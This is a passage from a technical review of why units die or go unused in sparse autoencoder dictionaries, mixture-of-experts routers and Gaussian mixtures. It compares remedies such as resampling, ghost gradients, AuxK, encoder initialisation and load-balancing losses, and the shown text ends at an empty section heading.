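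An expert's early lead spreads to more of the data when the router's inputs are poorly centred. Expert $j$'s score is $w_j \cdot u$, where $w_j$ is its row of router weights and $u = x - b_{router}$. An update on input $u$ changes the expert's score on another input $u'$ in proportion to $u \cdot u'$. If all inputs share a large offset from $b_{router}$, this product is positive for nearly every pair, so an update that raises the expert's score on one input also raises it on nearly all the others. Mudide and colleagues initialize $b_{router}$ to the geometric median of a batch, which removes most of that offset.

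Centring also limits how much of the data one expert can take. An expert with the highest score at $u$ has the lowest score at $-u$, so it cannot take both. If the inputs are distributed symmetrically around $b_{router}$, no expert can take more than half of them. Half is still far more than an even share among many experts, and this limit no longer holds if $b_{router}$ drifts away from the centre during training or the data are asymmetric.

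Researchers saw this loop in mixture-of-experts models long before anyone built a routed dictionary. *Learning Factored Representations in a Deep Mixture of Experts* (2013) reports that under plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the experts that did best on the first few examples came to dominate the rest. Every expert in that model contributed to the output, weighted by its gate, so the neglected experts still received small gradients. *Sparsely-gated Mixture-of-Expert Layers for CNN Interpretability* (2022) describes the same process in image networks, where the neglected experts' weights stayed at or near zero. A router that selects a single expert should make the imbalance worse, because the experts it doesn't select learn nothing.

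*Unbiased Gradient Estimation with Balanced Assignments for Mixtures of Experts* (2021) reports that training with gate-weighted outputs like those above succeeded only with both a load-balancing loss and a sampling scheme that spread inputs evenly over the experts. The loop may not be the only cause of imbalance. *Mixture of Experts (MoE)* (2025), a survey, also lists uneven training data and the design of the gate. There is little evidence for routed dictionaries. Mudide and colleagues used a load-balancing loss throughout and report reconstruction error, not the load on each expert, so their results can't show how much imbalance the loop would cause without that loss.

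### How a small mixing weight loses territory

A mixture has no separate router. It assigns inputs through the responsibilities, which follow from the components' own centres, covariances and mixing weights. For two components $g$ and $h$, the log of the ratio of their responsibilities is

$$\ln\frac{r_g(x)}{r_h(x)} = \ln\frac{\pi_g}{\pi_h} + \ln \mathcal{N}(x \mid \mu_g, C_g) - \ln \mathcal{N}(x \mid \mu_h, C_h)$$

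The boundary between their territories is where this equals zero. With unit variance in one dimension and $\mu_h > \mu_g$, it lies at

$$x^* = \frac{\mu_g + \mu_h}{2} + \frac{\ln(\pi_g/\pi_h)}{\mu_h - \mu_g}$$

The boundary between two components is halfway between their centres when their weights are equal, and moves towards the lighter component when they are not. For example, if two unit-variance Gaussians have centres at 0 and 2 and weights 0.9 and 0.1, the boundary is at $1 + \ln(9)/2 \approx 2.10$, beyond the lighter component's centre. At $x = 2$ the lighter component has a responsibility of only 0.45, so a point exactly at its centre is assigned to the heavier one.

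If the data come from this mixture, the small component generates 10 percent of the points but has the highest responsibility for only 6.2 percent. Measuring load by counting top responsibilities therefore makes small components look smaller than they are when components overlap.

Hard assignment, which counts each point only towards its top component, makes the shrinkage compound, while soft assignment does not, at least once the centres and covariances are right. Expectation-maximisation (EM), the classical training method, uses soft assignment. It alternates between computing responsibilities and refitting the components, and sets each new weight to the component's average responsibility. In the example that average is exactly 0.1, so the weight does not change. Under hard assignment the new weight is 0.062, which moves the boundary further out, and the next weight is 0.044. With the centres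 held fixed, the weight ends up near 0.012.

### Near-certain assignments in thousands of dimensions

The mixing weights matter much less when $d$ is large. If two components differ by 0.1 standard deviations in each coordinate, one coordinate gives almost no evidence about which of them produced a point. Over 4,096 independent coordinates, the evidence adds up to an average log ratio of $4096 \times 0.1^2 / 2 \approx 20.5$, or odds of about 800 million to one. A ninefold difference in mixing weight changes the log ratio by only 2.2.

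Real activations have correlated coordinates, so they contain less independent evidence than the same number of independent coordinates would. A mixture of factor analysers treats all variation outside a component's few local directions as independent noise, so its responsibilities can still be near-certain. Tang, Salakhutdinov and Hinton (2012), in *Deep Mixtures of Factor Analysers*, expected such certainty in high-dimensional data and kept only the most probable component for each input. Gepperth and Pfülb (2019), in *Gradient-based training of Gaussian Mixture Models for High-Dimensional Streaming Data*, measured it in mixtures of 64 components. The top component's average responsibility ranged from 0.993 on MNIST (handwritten digits with 784 pixels each) to 0.9997 on fruit photographs with 30,000 values each.

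Near-certainty removes the training signal for all the other components. The gradients of the log-likelihood for one input are

$$\frac{\partial \ln p(x)}{\partial \mu_g} = r_g(x)\, C_g^{-1}(x - \mu_g), \qquad \frac{\partial \ln p(x)}{\partial \xi_g} = r_g(x) - \pi_g$$

where $\xi_g$ is the score whose softmax gives $\pi_g$. A component with negligible responsibility everywhere has a centre that doesn't move and a weight that only falls. In principle its responsibility is never exactly zero. In 32-bit arithmetic it often is, because, as Gepperth and Pfülb point out, a ratio of $e^{-104}$ already underflows.

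### One component takes nearly everything

Training can stall with one component covering the whole dataset. *A Rigorous Link Between Self-Organizing Maps and Gaussian Mixture Models* (2020) describes a solution in which one component has a weight near 1 and its centre and covariance match the mean and covariance of the data. The other components have no responsibility, so they receive no gradient. Gepperth and Pfülb found a milder form, with a few large components and many that had never left their starting values. It appeared on all seven of their datasets whenever they trained by plain SGD from small random centres.

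Learned variances probably help one component absorb most of the data. Suppose every point lies at squared distance $2d$ from each of two centres, and the first component has already widened its variance to 2 to fit such points while the second still has variance 1. The first component's log density is then higher by $0.153d$, or about 628 when $d$ is 4,096, which no plausible mixing weight could offset. A component that adapts early becomes broad and so takes the distant points that the others would need to adapt. Gepperth (2023) warns in *Large-scale gradient-based training of Mixtures of Factor Analyzers* that the centres have to converge before the covariances, and trains only the centres for the first 15 passes through the data.

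Keeping the variances fixed does not rule the problem out. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Is $\sqrt{d}$ Separation Necessary for Gradient EM to Learn Gaussian Mixtures*, study a mixture in which every component has unit variance in every direction, and training adjusts only the centres and weights. They fit more components than the data contain and start each centre at a random draw from the data. Their proof turns on distances:

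- In high dimensions, a random draw lies about $\sqrt{d}$ from the centre of the cluster it came from. Every fitted centre therefore starts about that far from the flat subspace that contains the true centres.
- The fitted centres move towards this subspace, and the one that serves the largest cluster moves fastest.
- Let $h$ be the fastest centre's distance from the subspace and $\Delta$ the distance between true centres. Once $h^2 + \Delta^2$ is clearly below $d$, that centre is closer than any other to essentially all the data, including the data from other clusters. The remaining components lose their responsibility and stop moving.

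The fast centre comes to rest somewhere among the true centres. Zhang and colleagues prove that it can stay there for a number of steps exponential in $d$ when the true centres are $d^{0.5-\epsilon}$ apart. When they are at least $10\sqrt{d}$ apart, the fast centre does not come to rest there, and the same algorithm reaches a nearly perfect fit in polynomial time.

The theorem requires one true cluster to be strictly the largest, far fewer components than dimensions, and a $d$ much larger than the width of any real network. But Zhang and colleagues saw the same behaviour at modest sizes in a simulation that fitted ten components to two clusters whose centres were 6 standard deviations apart. Training found both clusters in 10 dimensions, whereas in 500 dimensions a single component took essentially all the weight and its centre stayed between the two. Training from random starting points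 failed in 500 dimensions even though the clusters barely overlap and someone who knew their true centres and weights would misplace only about one point in 800.

### The opposite failure

A component can also become far too narrow. If its centre is exactly on one data point, the density at that point grows like $\sigma^{-d}$ as the component's standard deviation $\sigma$ shrinks. The other components still cover the rest of the data, so the total likelihood has no upper limit. In 4,096 dimensions, each halving of $\sigma$ adds about 2,840 to the log-likelihood of that point.

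According to *A data driven equivariant approach to constrained Gaussian mixture modeling* (2016), the likelihood can become infinite when a component's variance vanishes along just one direction, if the component's centre and a data point coincide when projected onto that direction. Once EM comes close to such a solution, it converges to it extremely fast. Other spurious solutions have finite likelihood. In these, a component with tiny variance and weight describes a handful of points that happen to lie close together. *Model-based Clustering using Automatic Differentiation* (2020) notes that mixtures of factor analysers are prone to both problems.

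The usual remedy is a noise floor. A component's covariance $C_g$ includes the noise $\Psi$, so its determinant can't be smaller than that of $\Psi$. The density at the centre of a component is therefore at most

$$(2\pi)^{-d/2}\,|\Psi|^{-1/2}$$

which is finite as long as $\Psi$ stays away from zero. *Mixture-Models* (2024), which describes a Python library for fitting mixtures, gives two general ways to enforce this: restrict how small the covariances can get, or make all components share one covariance. Gepperth and Pfülb take the first route. They cap the precision, the inverse of the variance, so that no pixel's standard deviation falls below 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. Without a cap, a pixel that is black in every image would drive its precision up indefinitely.

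Sharing only $\Psi$ works for a different reason. Lowering the shared noise to raise the density at a few points would lower the density at every point that does not lie exactly in its component's local subspace, which in a large dataset is nearly all of them.

Neither version stops a component from settling on very few points. The floor limits how much likelihood the component can gain there, but that limit may still be high. Some language model activations are obvious candidates for this. For example, if every text begins with the same start marker, the activation at that position is always identical, so the narrowness of a component fitted to it accurately reflects the data.

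### Repairs for unused centres

When assignments are nearly certain, a mixture behaves much like k-means, which assigns each point to its nearest centre and then moves each centre to the average of its points. A centre with no points has no average to move to. Vector quantisation, which replaces each vector with the nearest entry in a codebook, has the same problem, because an entry that is never the nearest never changes.

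The k-means++ procedure picks starting centres one at a time from the data, favouring points far from the centres already chosen, so that few centres start without any points. During training, common k-means implementations move an empty centre to the point farthest from its assigned centre, and some split the largest cluster in two. Codebook training often replaces an entry whose recent use has dropped below a threshold with a random vector from the current batch. Another remedy, a precursor of load balancing, penalises centres that are chosen often, for instance by multiplying each centre's distances by the number of times it has been chosen.

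The last family trains the losers as well. Gepperth and Pfülb arrange their 64 components on an 8-by-8 grid, and each input trains the best component together with its neighbours on the grid. The neighbourhood starts wide and shrinks by 10 percent whenever progress stalls, until each input trains only one component. This pulls along components that would otherwise have stayed at their starting values. The difference in final log-likelihood, where higher is better, was large:

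| Dataset | Dimensions | With neighbours | Without |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 784 | 205.5 | 124.1 |
| Devanagari letters | 1,024 | −16.0 | −263.4 |
| House numbers | 3,072 | 1,328.1 | 863.2 |
| Fruit photographs | 30,000 | 12,095.8 | 331.2 |

An online version of EM without k-means seeding also left many components unconverged on the house-number and fruit datasets. These experiments used images and at most 64 components, though, and a dictionary for a language model may have 500 times as many.

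### The mixtures trained on Llama and Gemma

Shafran and colleagues came closest to testing this at dictionary scale. They trained twelve mixtures, each with about 1,000, 8,000 or 32,000 components, on the residual streams of Llama-3.1-8B (layers 8 and 22) and Gemma-2-2B (layers 6 and 18). They used 100 million activations per mixture, taken from the Pile, a large text collection. They initialized the centres with k-means on a sample of 4 million activations, and started with equal mixing weights, random local directions and the shared noise $\Psi$ at the identity matrix. They then trained all these parameters together by gradient descent on the negative log-likelihood.

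Several of these choices help prevent the failures above. K-means starts nearly every component with some data, on average 125 sampled activations each in the largest mixtures, and the shared $\Psi$ makes it hard for a single component to shrink without limit. Training the centres and covariances together goes against Gepperth's advice, but k-means has already largely fitted the centres.

Shafran and colleagues also compared three ways of choosing the starting centres:

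| Starting centres | Steps to converge | Distance between learned centres (mean ± s.d.) |
|---|---|---|
| Random data points | 26,136 | 143.8 ± 106.2 |
| K-means | 28,008 | 108.3 ± 65.4 |
| Random Gaussian draws | 38,880 | 71.9 ± 10.3 |

Both alternatives ended with a worse likelihood than k-means. The narrow spread in the last row may mean that most of the centres stayed close to where they started, because independent random draws in thousands of dimensions are all nearly the same distance apart. The distances don't prove this, since centres that moved could also end up evenly spaced.

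The paper does not report how many components are empty or tiny, how the mixing weights are distributed, or how large the largest load is. It classifies components as broad or narrow by meaning, so a broad component can still have an ordinary load. A broad component covers a theme such as films or emotions, and a narrow one covers a particular word such as "National". Larger mixtures had a higher proportion of narrow components, although in Llama most were still broad even with 32,000 components.

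Reconstruction error gives some indirect evidence that the extra components do something. Going from 8,000 to 32,000 components reduced it by 11 percent at layer 6 of Gemma and by 4 percent at layer 18. Plain k-means improved by 13 and 10 percent over the same range, so much of the gain may come from the starting centres. We also can't tell from the improvement how many of the 24,000 additional components are in use. Shafran and colleagues have released all twelve mixtures, so anyone could check the mixing weights. If all 32,000 components were used equally, each would account for about 3,100 training activations, whereas a component with a weight below 1 in 100 million would account for less than one.

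## Do resampling, ghost gradients and auxiliary losses revive whole groups?

A silent group gets no gradient from the reconstruction error, so reviving it requires either new weights or a second loss. Researchers developed both kinds of remedy for single latents in 2023 and 2024. Fel and colleagues adapted one of them, the auxiliary top-k loss, to block dictionaries. They also initialize the encoder in a way that had already helped ordinary SAEs, but they don't report how many groups either measure saves. The group versions of resampling and ghost gradients below are derived from the single-latent procedures.

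### Resampling

Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, trained SAEs on a one-layer language model and gave dead latents new weights four times per run. These SAEs used a ReLU and an $\ell_1$ penalty instead of top-k selection. The procedure was:

1. At training steps 25,000, 50,000, 75,000 and 100,000, find the latents that have not fired in the previous 12,500 steps (about 100 million inputs).
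2. Compute the loss on a random sample of 819,200 inputs.
3. Give each of these inputs a probability proportional to the square of its loss.
4. For each dead latent, draw one input with these probabilities, rescale it to length 1, and use it as the latent's decoder direction.
5. Point the latent's encoder the same way, at 0.2 times the average encoder length of living latents, and set its bias to zero.
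6. Reset Adam's running averages for every changed weight.

Resampling lowered the total loss and produced more latents that looked interpretable. It also worked better than reinitialising dead latents at random. But the loss still jumped when latents got new weights, and training diverged if resampling happened too often. Anthropic, where this work began, had stopped resampling by April 2024. Its *Circuits Updates* (2024), a series of informal research notes, reported that under 1 percent of latents were dead without resampling and that resampling no longer improved the loss.

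Resampling a dead group requires $b$ new directions instead of one. The obvious extension is to draw $b$ badly reconstructed inputs, one per direction, but these inputs may be unrelated. With $b = 4$, they might be a weekday in a French text, a closing bracket in Python code, a chess move and a street address. The new group then activates on all four, so its activation doesn't identify a single concept.

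Further training puts little pressure on the group to separate the four concepts. When one occurs alone, it takes up one of the $k$ places, as it would with a group of its own. When two occur together, they take up one place instead of two.

Dimension utilisation does not reveal the problem either. If the four concepts are equally common and strong, and each uses its own axis, the group's utilisation is between 0.75 and 1. A plot of the codes is more informative, because the codes of unrelated concepts lie along four separate lines, while those of a ring or a curved surface also fill the space between the axes.

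Mixing concepts can also waste places in the top $k$. Suppose two circular concepts have lost their groups and two dead groups with $b = 2$ are available. If each group gets one direction from each circle, reconstructing either circle takes both groups, whereas one group would be enough if it had both directions of that circle.

A better procedure would draw one badly reconstructed input, collect, say, a few hundred similar inputs from the sample, and stack their reconstruction errors as the rows of a matrix $R$. The group's decoder would then be the first $b$ right singular vectors of $R$, which are the $b$ perpendicular directions that capture the most squared error on these inputs.

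Two details affect whether this finds a whole concept:

- Similarity should refer to the activations $x$, not to the errors. Errors a quarter turn apart on a circle are perpendicular, so selecting similar errors would pick out one arc and miss the rest.
- The mean error should stay in $R$, because a group has no centre of its own and its contribution $z_g D_g$ has to supply the mean as well.

Too few neighbours cover only part of a concept, while too many bring in other concepts. Finding the neighbours adds little compute. With $G = 32{,}768$, $b = 4$, $d = 768$ and 330 dead groups, comparing each drawn input with the whole sample takes about a quarter as many multiplications as encoding one batch of 8,192 inputs. Computing the errors on the sample requires processing 100 such batches, but ordinary resampling needs that step too.

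### How strongly should a new group start?

The factor of 0.2 in step 5 limits how much a new latent disturbs the rest of the dictionary. Suppose the dictionary already explains 80 percent of the squared length of an input $x$, and the error $r$ is perpendicular to the reconstruction $\hat{x}$. A new latent that points along $x$ and starts at full strength adds a second copy of the input. The error changes from $r$ to $r - x = -\hat{x}$, so its squared length rises from 20 to 80 percent of the input's. At a strength of 0.2, the error is $0.8r - 0.2\hat{x}$ and its squared length is 16 percent of the input's, which is the minimum for any strength in this case.

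Starting a new group at low strength causes a different problem under top-k selection, because the group gets no gradient until it outranks existing ones. In the earlier example with Gaussian codes, the cut-off length was about 4.5. If activations have length $\sqrt{768}$, a group at full strength reaches the cut-off when its subspace holds 2.6 percent of the input's squared length. At half strength it needs 10 percent, and at a strength of 0.2 it needs 65 percent. A group built from errors that make up 20 percent of the input would therefore not be selected at a strength of 0.2.

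Starting a new group at low strength is less necessary when its directions come from the reconstruction errors. If the error $r$ is perpendicular to the reconstruction $\hat{x}$, the part of $x$ that lies along $r$ is $r$ itself, so a new group at full strength adds only what was missing. This holds only on inputs like the ones that supplied the errors. On other inputs, existing groups may already cover the new subspace, and the new group would then duplicate what they reconstruct there.

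The choice matters especially for Fel and colleagues' Grassmannian version. All its groups share one encoder scale, so starting one group at reduced strength would weaken all the others. Resampling from whole inputs would cause the jump from 20 to 80 percent described above. One workaround is to rank a new group by its full code length but multiply its contribution by a factor that rises from 0 to 1 over the following steps. The new group would still push another out of the top $k$ while the factor rises.

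### Ghost gradients

In January 2024, Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) described ghost gradients as a replacement for resampling. Each training step includes a second pass that uses only the latents that have not fired for 2 million tokens. A ReLU would block the gradient wherever a latent's score $a_i$ is negative, so this pass uses $e^{a_i}$ instead. With $d_i$ as the latent's decoder direction, the extra loss is

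$$L_{\text{ghost}} = c\,\|r - \hat{r}\|^2, \qquad \hat{r} = s\sum_{i \in \text{dead}} e^{a_i} d_i$$

The factor $s$ makes $\hat{r}$ half as long as the error $r$, and $c$ makes the extra loss equal to the ordinary reconstruction loss. Both factors are held constant in the gradient, so it trains the dead latents to predict the error left by the live ones.

Anthropic found very few dead latents with this method, and often none. With the same number of living latents, its SAEs were at least as good as those trained with resampling, although training took roughly twice the compute.

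In February, Anthropic reported that a bug had marked every latent as dead at the start of training, and that fixing it made the loss worse. Ghost gradients had helped a lot on one-layer models but made little difference in early tests on larger ones. In March, Anthropic reported that ghost gradients no longer gave a meaningful improvement after other changes to training, including bug fixes. Its April setup used neither ghost gradients nor resampling.

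The name "ghost gradients" can be misleading in later papers. *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words* (2025) reports that "Ghost Grad" prevented much of the growth in dead latents. But the loss it describes uses only the top-scoring dead latents, has a fixed weight of 1/32 and follows Gao and colleagues, so the result is evidence for AuxK rather than ghost gradients.

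A group version would not need the exponential, because a signed code has a gradient at any value. Applying the exponential to each entry would even do harm, since it would confine the group to one corner of its subspace, and which corner would depend on the arbitrary choice of axes. The natural substitute is the plain sum over dead groups,

$$\hat{r} = s\sum_{g \in \text{dead}} z_g D_g = s\Big(x \sum_{g \in \text{dead}} W_g D_g + \sum_{g \in \text{dead}} c_g D_g\Big)$$

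Apart from the rescaling, the dead groups in this formula together form a single linear map from $x$ to the error. The loss depends only on the sum of the products $W_g D_g$, not on how that sum is divided among the groups. Nothing therefore encourages a group to specialise in one concept, which is a serious weakness. Single latents avoided this because the exponential is not linear.

The loss also does not always lengthen the codes. For a given input, making $\hat{r}$ longer reduces the loss only if $\hat{r}$ is within 60 degrees of $r$, that is, if its direction accounts for at least a quarter of the squared error. At wider angles, the gradient turns $\hat{r}$ towards $r$ but also shortens it. Selecting a few dead groups per input would restore the missing nonlinearity and make the method very close to AuxK.

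### AuxK on single latents

Gao and colleagues introduced AuxK in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*. On each input, they take the $k_{aux}$ dead latents with the highest scores and train them to reconstruct the error:

$$L = \|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \alpha\,\|r - W_{dec}\,z_{dead}\|^2$$

The usual settings are $k_{aux} = 512$ and $\alpha = 1/32$. More generally, $k_{aux}$ is a power of two near $d/2$, and results are not very sensitive to $k_{aux}$ or $\alpha$. The loss adds only about 10 percent to the compute because it reuses scores the encoder has already calculated.

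In the tests in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, up to 90 percent of latents died without any remedy, and the reconstruction error was substantially worse. In the paper's largest SAE, with 16 million latents trained on GPT-4 activations, 7 percent were dead. That SAE used the AuxK auxiliary loss and also started with its encoder parallel to its decoder. The paper attributes most of the reduction to the combination of the two, based on ablations with 2 million latents on GPT-2 small. The 7 percent might have fallen further with more training, because the largest run stopped before convergence, and in the ablations the number of dead latents generally fell during training after an early spike.

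*Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (late 2026) still used AuxK, with $k_{aux} = 256$, and recorded at most 3 dead latents out of 16,384. This is weak evidence that AuxK works, because those SAEs apparently had few dead latents to revive. The loss switched on only when some latent was dead, and it was off at all but the last two recorded checkpoints.

AuxK fails more clearly in other settings. Simon and colleagues showed that it cannot revive latents whose scores are always negative, which are common in models with large activation outliers. *SynthSAEBench* found that dead latents persisted with AuxK when only 15 latents were active per input. The problem was worst in Matryoshka SAEs, where the first part of the dictionary must also reconstruct the input on its own. An auxiliary loss adapted to the Matryoshka design left fewer dead latents and gave better SAEs,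 which suggests that the loss should match the structure of the dictionary.

*Adaptive Sparse Allocation with Mutual Choice & Feature Choice Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) applies a similar loss to latents that still fire, but too rarely. This could catch them before they die, but in a block dictionary it could also pull a group away from a concept that really is rare.

### AuxK on blocks

Fel and colleagues changed which groups get the auxiliary gradient. After selecting the $k$ groups with the longest codes, they train the next $k$ groups by length to reconstruct the error, with a weight of $1/k$. They do not track which groups are dead.

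| | AuxK on single latents | AuxK on blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Which units get the extra gradient | top 512 among dead latents | the $k$ groups just below the cut-off |
| Window of inactivity | 10 million tokens | none |
| Weight $\alpha$ | 1/32 | $1/k$ |
| Extra gradient for living units | no | yes |
| Extra gradient for a unit that always ranks low | yes, if its score is positive and among the highest of the dead | no |
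| Reported share dead | 7% at 16 million latents | none |

With $G = 32{,}768$ and $k = 16$, the block loss trains the 16 highest-ranked of the 32,752 unselected groups on each input. These 16 can differ between inputs, so the loss may train many more groups over a whole batch. But a group that ranks below 32nd on every input never gets a gradient from it.

In the Gaussian example, the cut-off is a code length of about 4.5 for the top 16 and about 4.3 for the top 32. A group whose encoder weights are 20 percent too small is selected about once every 46 batches and is a runner-up about once every 22, so the block loss roughly triples its chances to learn. A group at half the normal scale is a runner-up only about once in $3 \times 10^{14}$ inputs. The loss can therefore help keep a weak group from dying, but it does almost nothing for a group whose encoder weights are already far too small.

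The original AuxK avoids this because dead latents compete only with each other. When some revive, they leave the pool and others take their places. The block version has no such turnover, since a healthy group can be a runner-up on many inputs indefinitely.

This also means that living groups get gradients from inputs that do not belong to their concept. When groups are used evenly, each is a runner-up as often as it is selected. Each time it is a runner-up, the loss pulls it towards the part of the input that the selected groups missed, which may have nothing to do with what the group represents. The weight of the loss limits the damage, but it varies from $1/8$ to $1/64$ over the values of $k$ that Fel and colleagues swept, so their runs at different sparsity levels also differ in the strength of the auxiliary loss. They report no run without this loss that would show how much it worsens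 reconstruction.

In the threshold version, the auxiliary loss has to use the codes before thresholding, $u_g$, because the final codes of silent groups are all zero and cannot be ranked. The loss still trains only the group's encoder and decoder, and the threshold $\theta_g$ does not change until $u_g$ exceeds it.

A group loss closer to the original would keep a pool of dead groups and work like this:

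1. Mark a group as dead after 10 million inputs without a selection.
2. On each input, take the $k_{aux}$ dead groups with the longest codes, after dividing each length by the size of the group's encoder so that small weights are no disadvantage.
3. Train their combined output to match the error, and return a group to normal training once it has been selected again.

The auxiliary loss should use fewer groups than ordinary AuxK uses latents. With $d = 768$ and $b = 4$, 512 groups would provide 2,048 directions, which together could span the whole space and fit almost any error without any group learning a concept. Using 96 groups keeps the total at 384 directions, or $d/2$. If 330 groups are dead and evenly matched, each then gets a gradient on about 29 percent of inputs, compared with practically none under the runner-up rule.

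Signed codes give this version an advantage over ordinary AuxK because it can also reach groups with negative scores. Dictionaries that put a rectifier inside the group, such as SMixAE, Francel's (2026) design for language models, would lose that advantage. When Fel and colleagues tested SMixAE on synthetic sums of shapes, replacing its rectifier with signed codes and its activation function with block selection raised the variance recovered per shape from 0.71 to 0.85. They did not measure group deaths, so it is unknown whether the change also kept more groups alive.

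Even a well-targeted auxiliary loss may not get a group selected. The loss trains the group to match the error, so the group's code grows only as long as needed to match it. If the missing concept always contributes less than the weakest selected group, the revived group can reconstruct the concept perfectly and still miss the top $k$. Raising $k$ or letting it vary between inputs would help such a group more than strengthening the auxiliary loss.

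The same starvation can occur in other dictionaries that select a fixed number of groups. Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, propose one called SASA, which selects the top groups on each input and penalises their rank. On GPT-2 at matched budgets, SASA kept families of related concepts together better than ordinary SAEs but reconstructed activations less accurately. Because this comparison is between two designs, it does not measure how much dead groups, or methods for reviving them, degrade a dictionary.

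### Starting the encoder at the decoder's transpose

Preventing deaths at the start may be more effective than these repairs. The April 2024 *Circuits Updates* reported a low death rate with the initial encoder set to the transpose of the decoder. That setup also changed the sparsity penalty and raised it gradually over the first 5 percent of training, so the initialisation alone does not explain the low death rate. Gao and colleagues isolated the initialisation's effect on reconstruction error and found that starting with parallel encoder and decoder directions lowered it substantially.

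The reason is easiest to see for a single group that has just been selected. Adding its contribution to an empty reconstruction changes the squared error by

$$-2\,x \cdot (z_g D_g) + \|z_g D_g\|^2$$

If $W_g = D_g^\top$ and the bias is zero, the first term is $-2\|xD_g^\top\|^2$, so it always reduces the error. If the encoder and decoder are random and unrelated, that term averages to zero and only the second remains. The group then makes the reconstruction worse on average, and training shortens its code. The group may drop out of the top $k$ before its decoder has learned anything useful.

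Fel and colleagues use the same initialisation for their block dictionary with a free encoder. They also scale the encoder so that the code lengths have the right order of magnitude, and say that this removes most dead blocks without an auxiliary loss. They report no count of dead blocks and no ablation to support this claim. Their training objective also includes AuxK for all three versions, so we cannot tell from the finished dictionaries how well the initialisation works alone.

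The scale should still matter for groups. A common scale doesn't affect the ranking at the first step, because it lengthens all codes equally. After that, only the selected groups can change. If all codes start too short, training lengthens those of the selected groups while the others stay short.

The size of this gap depends on $b$. Under the limit $\|D_g\|_F \leq 1$, $b$ perpendicular directions of equal length can each have length at most $1/\sqrt{b}$. If a decoder starts at that limit and the encoder is its plain transpose, then

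$$x D_g^\top D_g = \frac{1}{b}\,x Q_g^\top Q_g$$

where the rows of $Q_g$ are the same directions at length 1. The group reproduces only a quarter of the part of $x$ in its subspace when $b = 4$, and a sixteenth when $b = 16$. Selected groups would have to grow by up to those factors. In the Gaussian example, being at half the normal scale was already enough to silence a group for good. Multiplying the initial encoder by $b$ removes the shortfall, although a slightly smaller factor may be better because the contributions of the $k$ selected groups overlap.

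This might also explain why Gao and colleagues found that the initial size of the encoder made no difference once it was parallel to the decoder. Each of their latents has one direction of length 1, so $b = 1$ and the plain transpose already has the right scale. However, in this test they compared reconstruction error but not the number of dead latents.

### Giving every silent group a gradient

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) describes a later approach for SAEs whose latents have learned thresholds. It adds a small loss that penalises each latent that does not fire, in proportion to how far it is below its threshold. Anthropic found this extremely helpful for reducing dead latents but gave no death rates. The approach also uses a sample of data to set the initial biases so that each of the $m$ latents fires on a fraction $10{,}000/m$ of inputs.

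Both ideas carry over to the threshold version of the block dictionary, where silent groups have no other way back. For the initialisation, one would record the lengths of $u_g$ on a sample and set each $\theta_g$ so that the group fires on a share $k/G$ of inputs. With $G = 32{,}768$ and $k = 16$, a sample of 819,200 inputs would contain about 400 firings per group, which is enough to place the threshold. A group nearly perpendicular to a large mean would simply get a lower threshold. For the extra loss, the natural form is

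$$L_P = \lambda_P \sum_g \max\big(\theta_g - \|u_g\|_2,\; 0\big)\,\|D_g\|_F$$

This loss lowers a group's threshold and lengthens its code on every input where the group is silent, so it reaches the groups that the runner-up loss misses.

However, the loss does not depend on what the dictionary fails to reconstruct. It lengthens codes fastest along the directions in which activations are largest, so over many steps it turns all the encoder directions of a silent group towards the same few directions. The group could then revive with most of its dimensions unused, or as a copy of other revived groups. Anthropic's weight for the loss is only $3 \times 10^{-6}$, which may be small enough for the reconstruction error to determine the final direction. Subtracting the mean activation first would at least keep the groups from all turning towards it.

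### Groups that pair images with captions

One study with "group-sparse" in its title does report fewer dead units, but its groups are of another kind. Kaushik, Barch and Fanelli (2026), in *Decomposing multimodal embedding spaces with group-sparse autoencoders*, worked with models that map images and text, or music and text, into a shared space. Ordinary SAEs trained on these embeddings often learn separate latents for each type of data. To encourage shared latents, Kaushik and colleagues encode an image and its caption as $z$ and $w$ and add the penalty

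$$\lambda \sum_i \sqrt{z_i^2 + w_i^2}$$

Each group contains one latent's two activations, one for the image and one for the caption. If an image activation and a caption activation both equal $a$, the penalty is $1.41\lambda a$ when they are on the same latent and $2\lambda a$ when they are on different latents. Each latent still has a single decoder direction. A second variant also excludes a random subset of latents from the top-k selection, the same subset for both the image and the caption.

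They then counted the latents that fired for neither type of data on 10,000 held-out pairs of images and captions:

| Embedding model | Latents | Ordinary SAE | With penalty | With penalty and masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SigLIP2 | 12,288 | 5,258 | 2,278 | 1,875 |
| AIMv2 | 12,288 | 9,673 | 8,339 | 7,977 |
| CLIP, trained on COCO | 8,192 | 58 | 39 | 45 |

On SigLIP2, the share of silent latents fell from 43 to 15 percent, mostly because of the penalty. On AIMv2, 65 percent were still silent with both measures. Some of the silent latents may just be rare, since the test set contains only 20,000 embeddings and a latent that fires on average once in 20,000 would stay silent on it about a third of the time.

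It is also unclear how much the masking worsens reconstruction. Kaushik and colleagues chose the amount of masking for CLIP so that explained variance stayed close to that of the penalty-only version, but they report no reconstruction figures for any version. They do show that the sparse codes became more useful for matching images to text. On SigLIP2 embeddings, zero-shot ImageNet accuracy rose from 45.1 to 48.1 percent, compared with 68.6 percent for the original embeddings.

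We can infer little about block dictionaries from these results. The penalty has the same mathematical form as the one in the Group Lasso featurizer, but the featurizer's penalty acts on groups of directions and tends to make them inactive. The multimodal SAEs fix the number of active latents at 32, so the penalty may shrink the codes of frequent latents and let others into the top $k$. Kaushik and colleagues did not test this explanation.

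The masking is easier to transfer. One could hide each group with probability $p$ before selecting the top $k$, which would extend the selection to about rank $k/(1-p)$. With $k = 16$, the selection would reach only about rank 20 at $p = 0.2$, or rank 27 at $p = 0.4$, the highest value they tried for CLIP. The runner-up loss reaches further, but a group selected through masking trains on the main reconstruction loss at full weight. However, the best group for an input would be hidden a fraction $p$ of the time, so other groups would learn to reconstruct that input without it, which could produce duplicates.

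## Do load-balancing losses from mixture-of-experts models carry over?

Resampling and auxiliary losses repair units that are already failing, whereas mixture-of-experts models usually penalize uneven use of experts throughout training. This penalty suits a routed dictionary whose experts are interchangeable pieces of one large dictionary, as in Mudide and colleagues' Switch SAE. It is much less suited to groups that each represent a concept, because some concepts are far more common than others.

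### The standard loss

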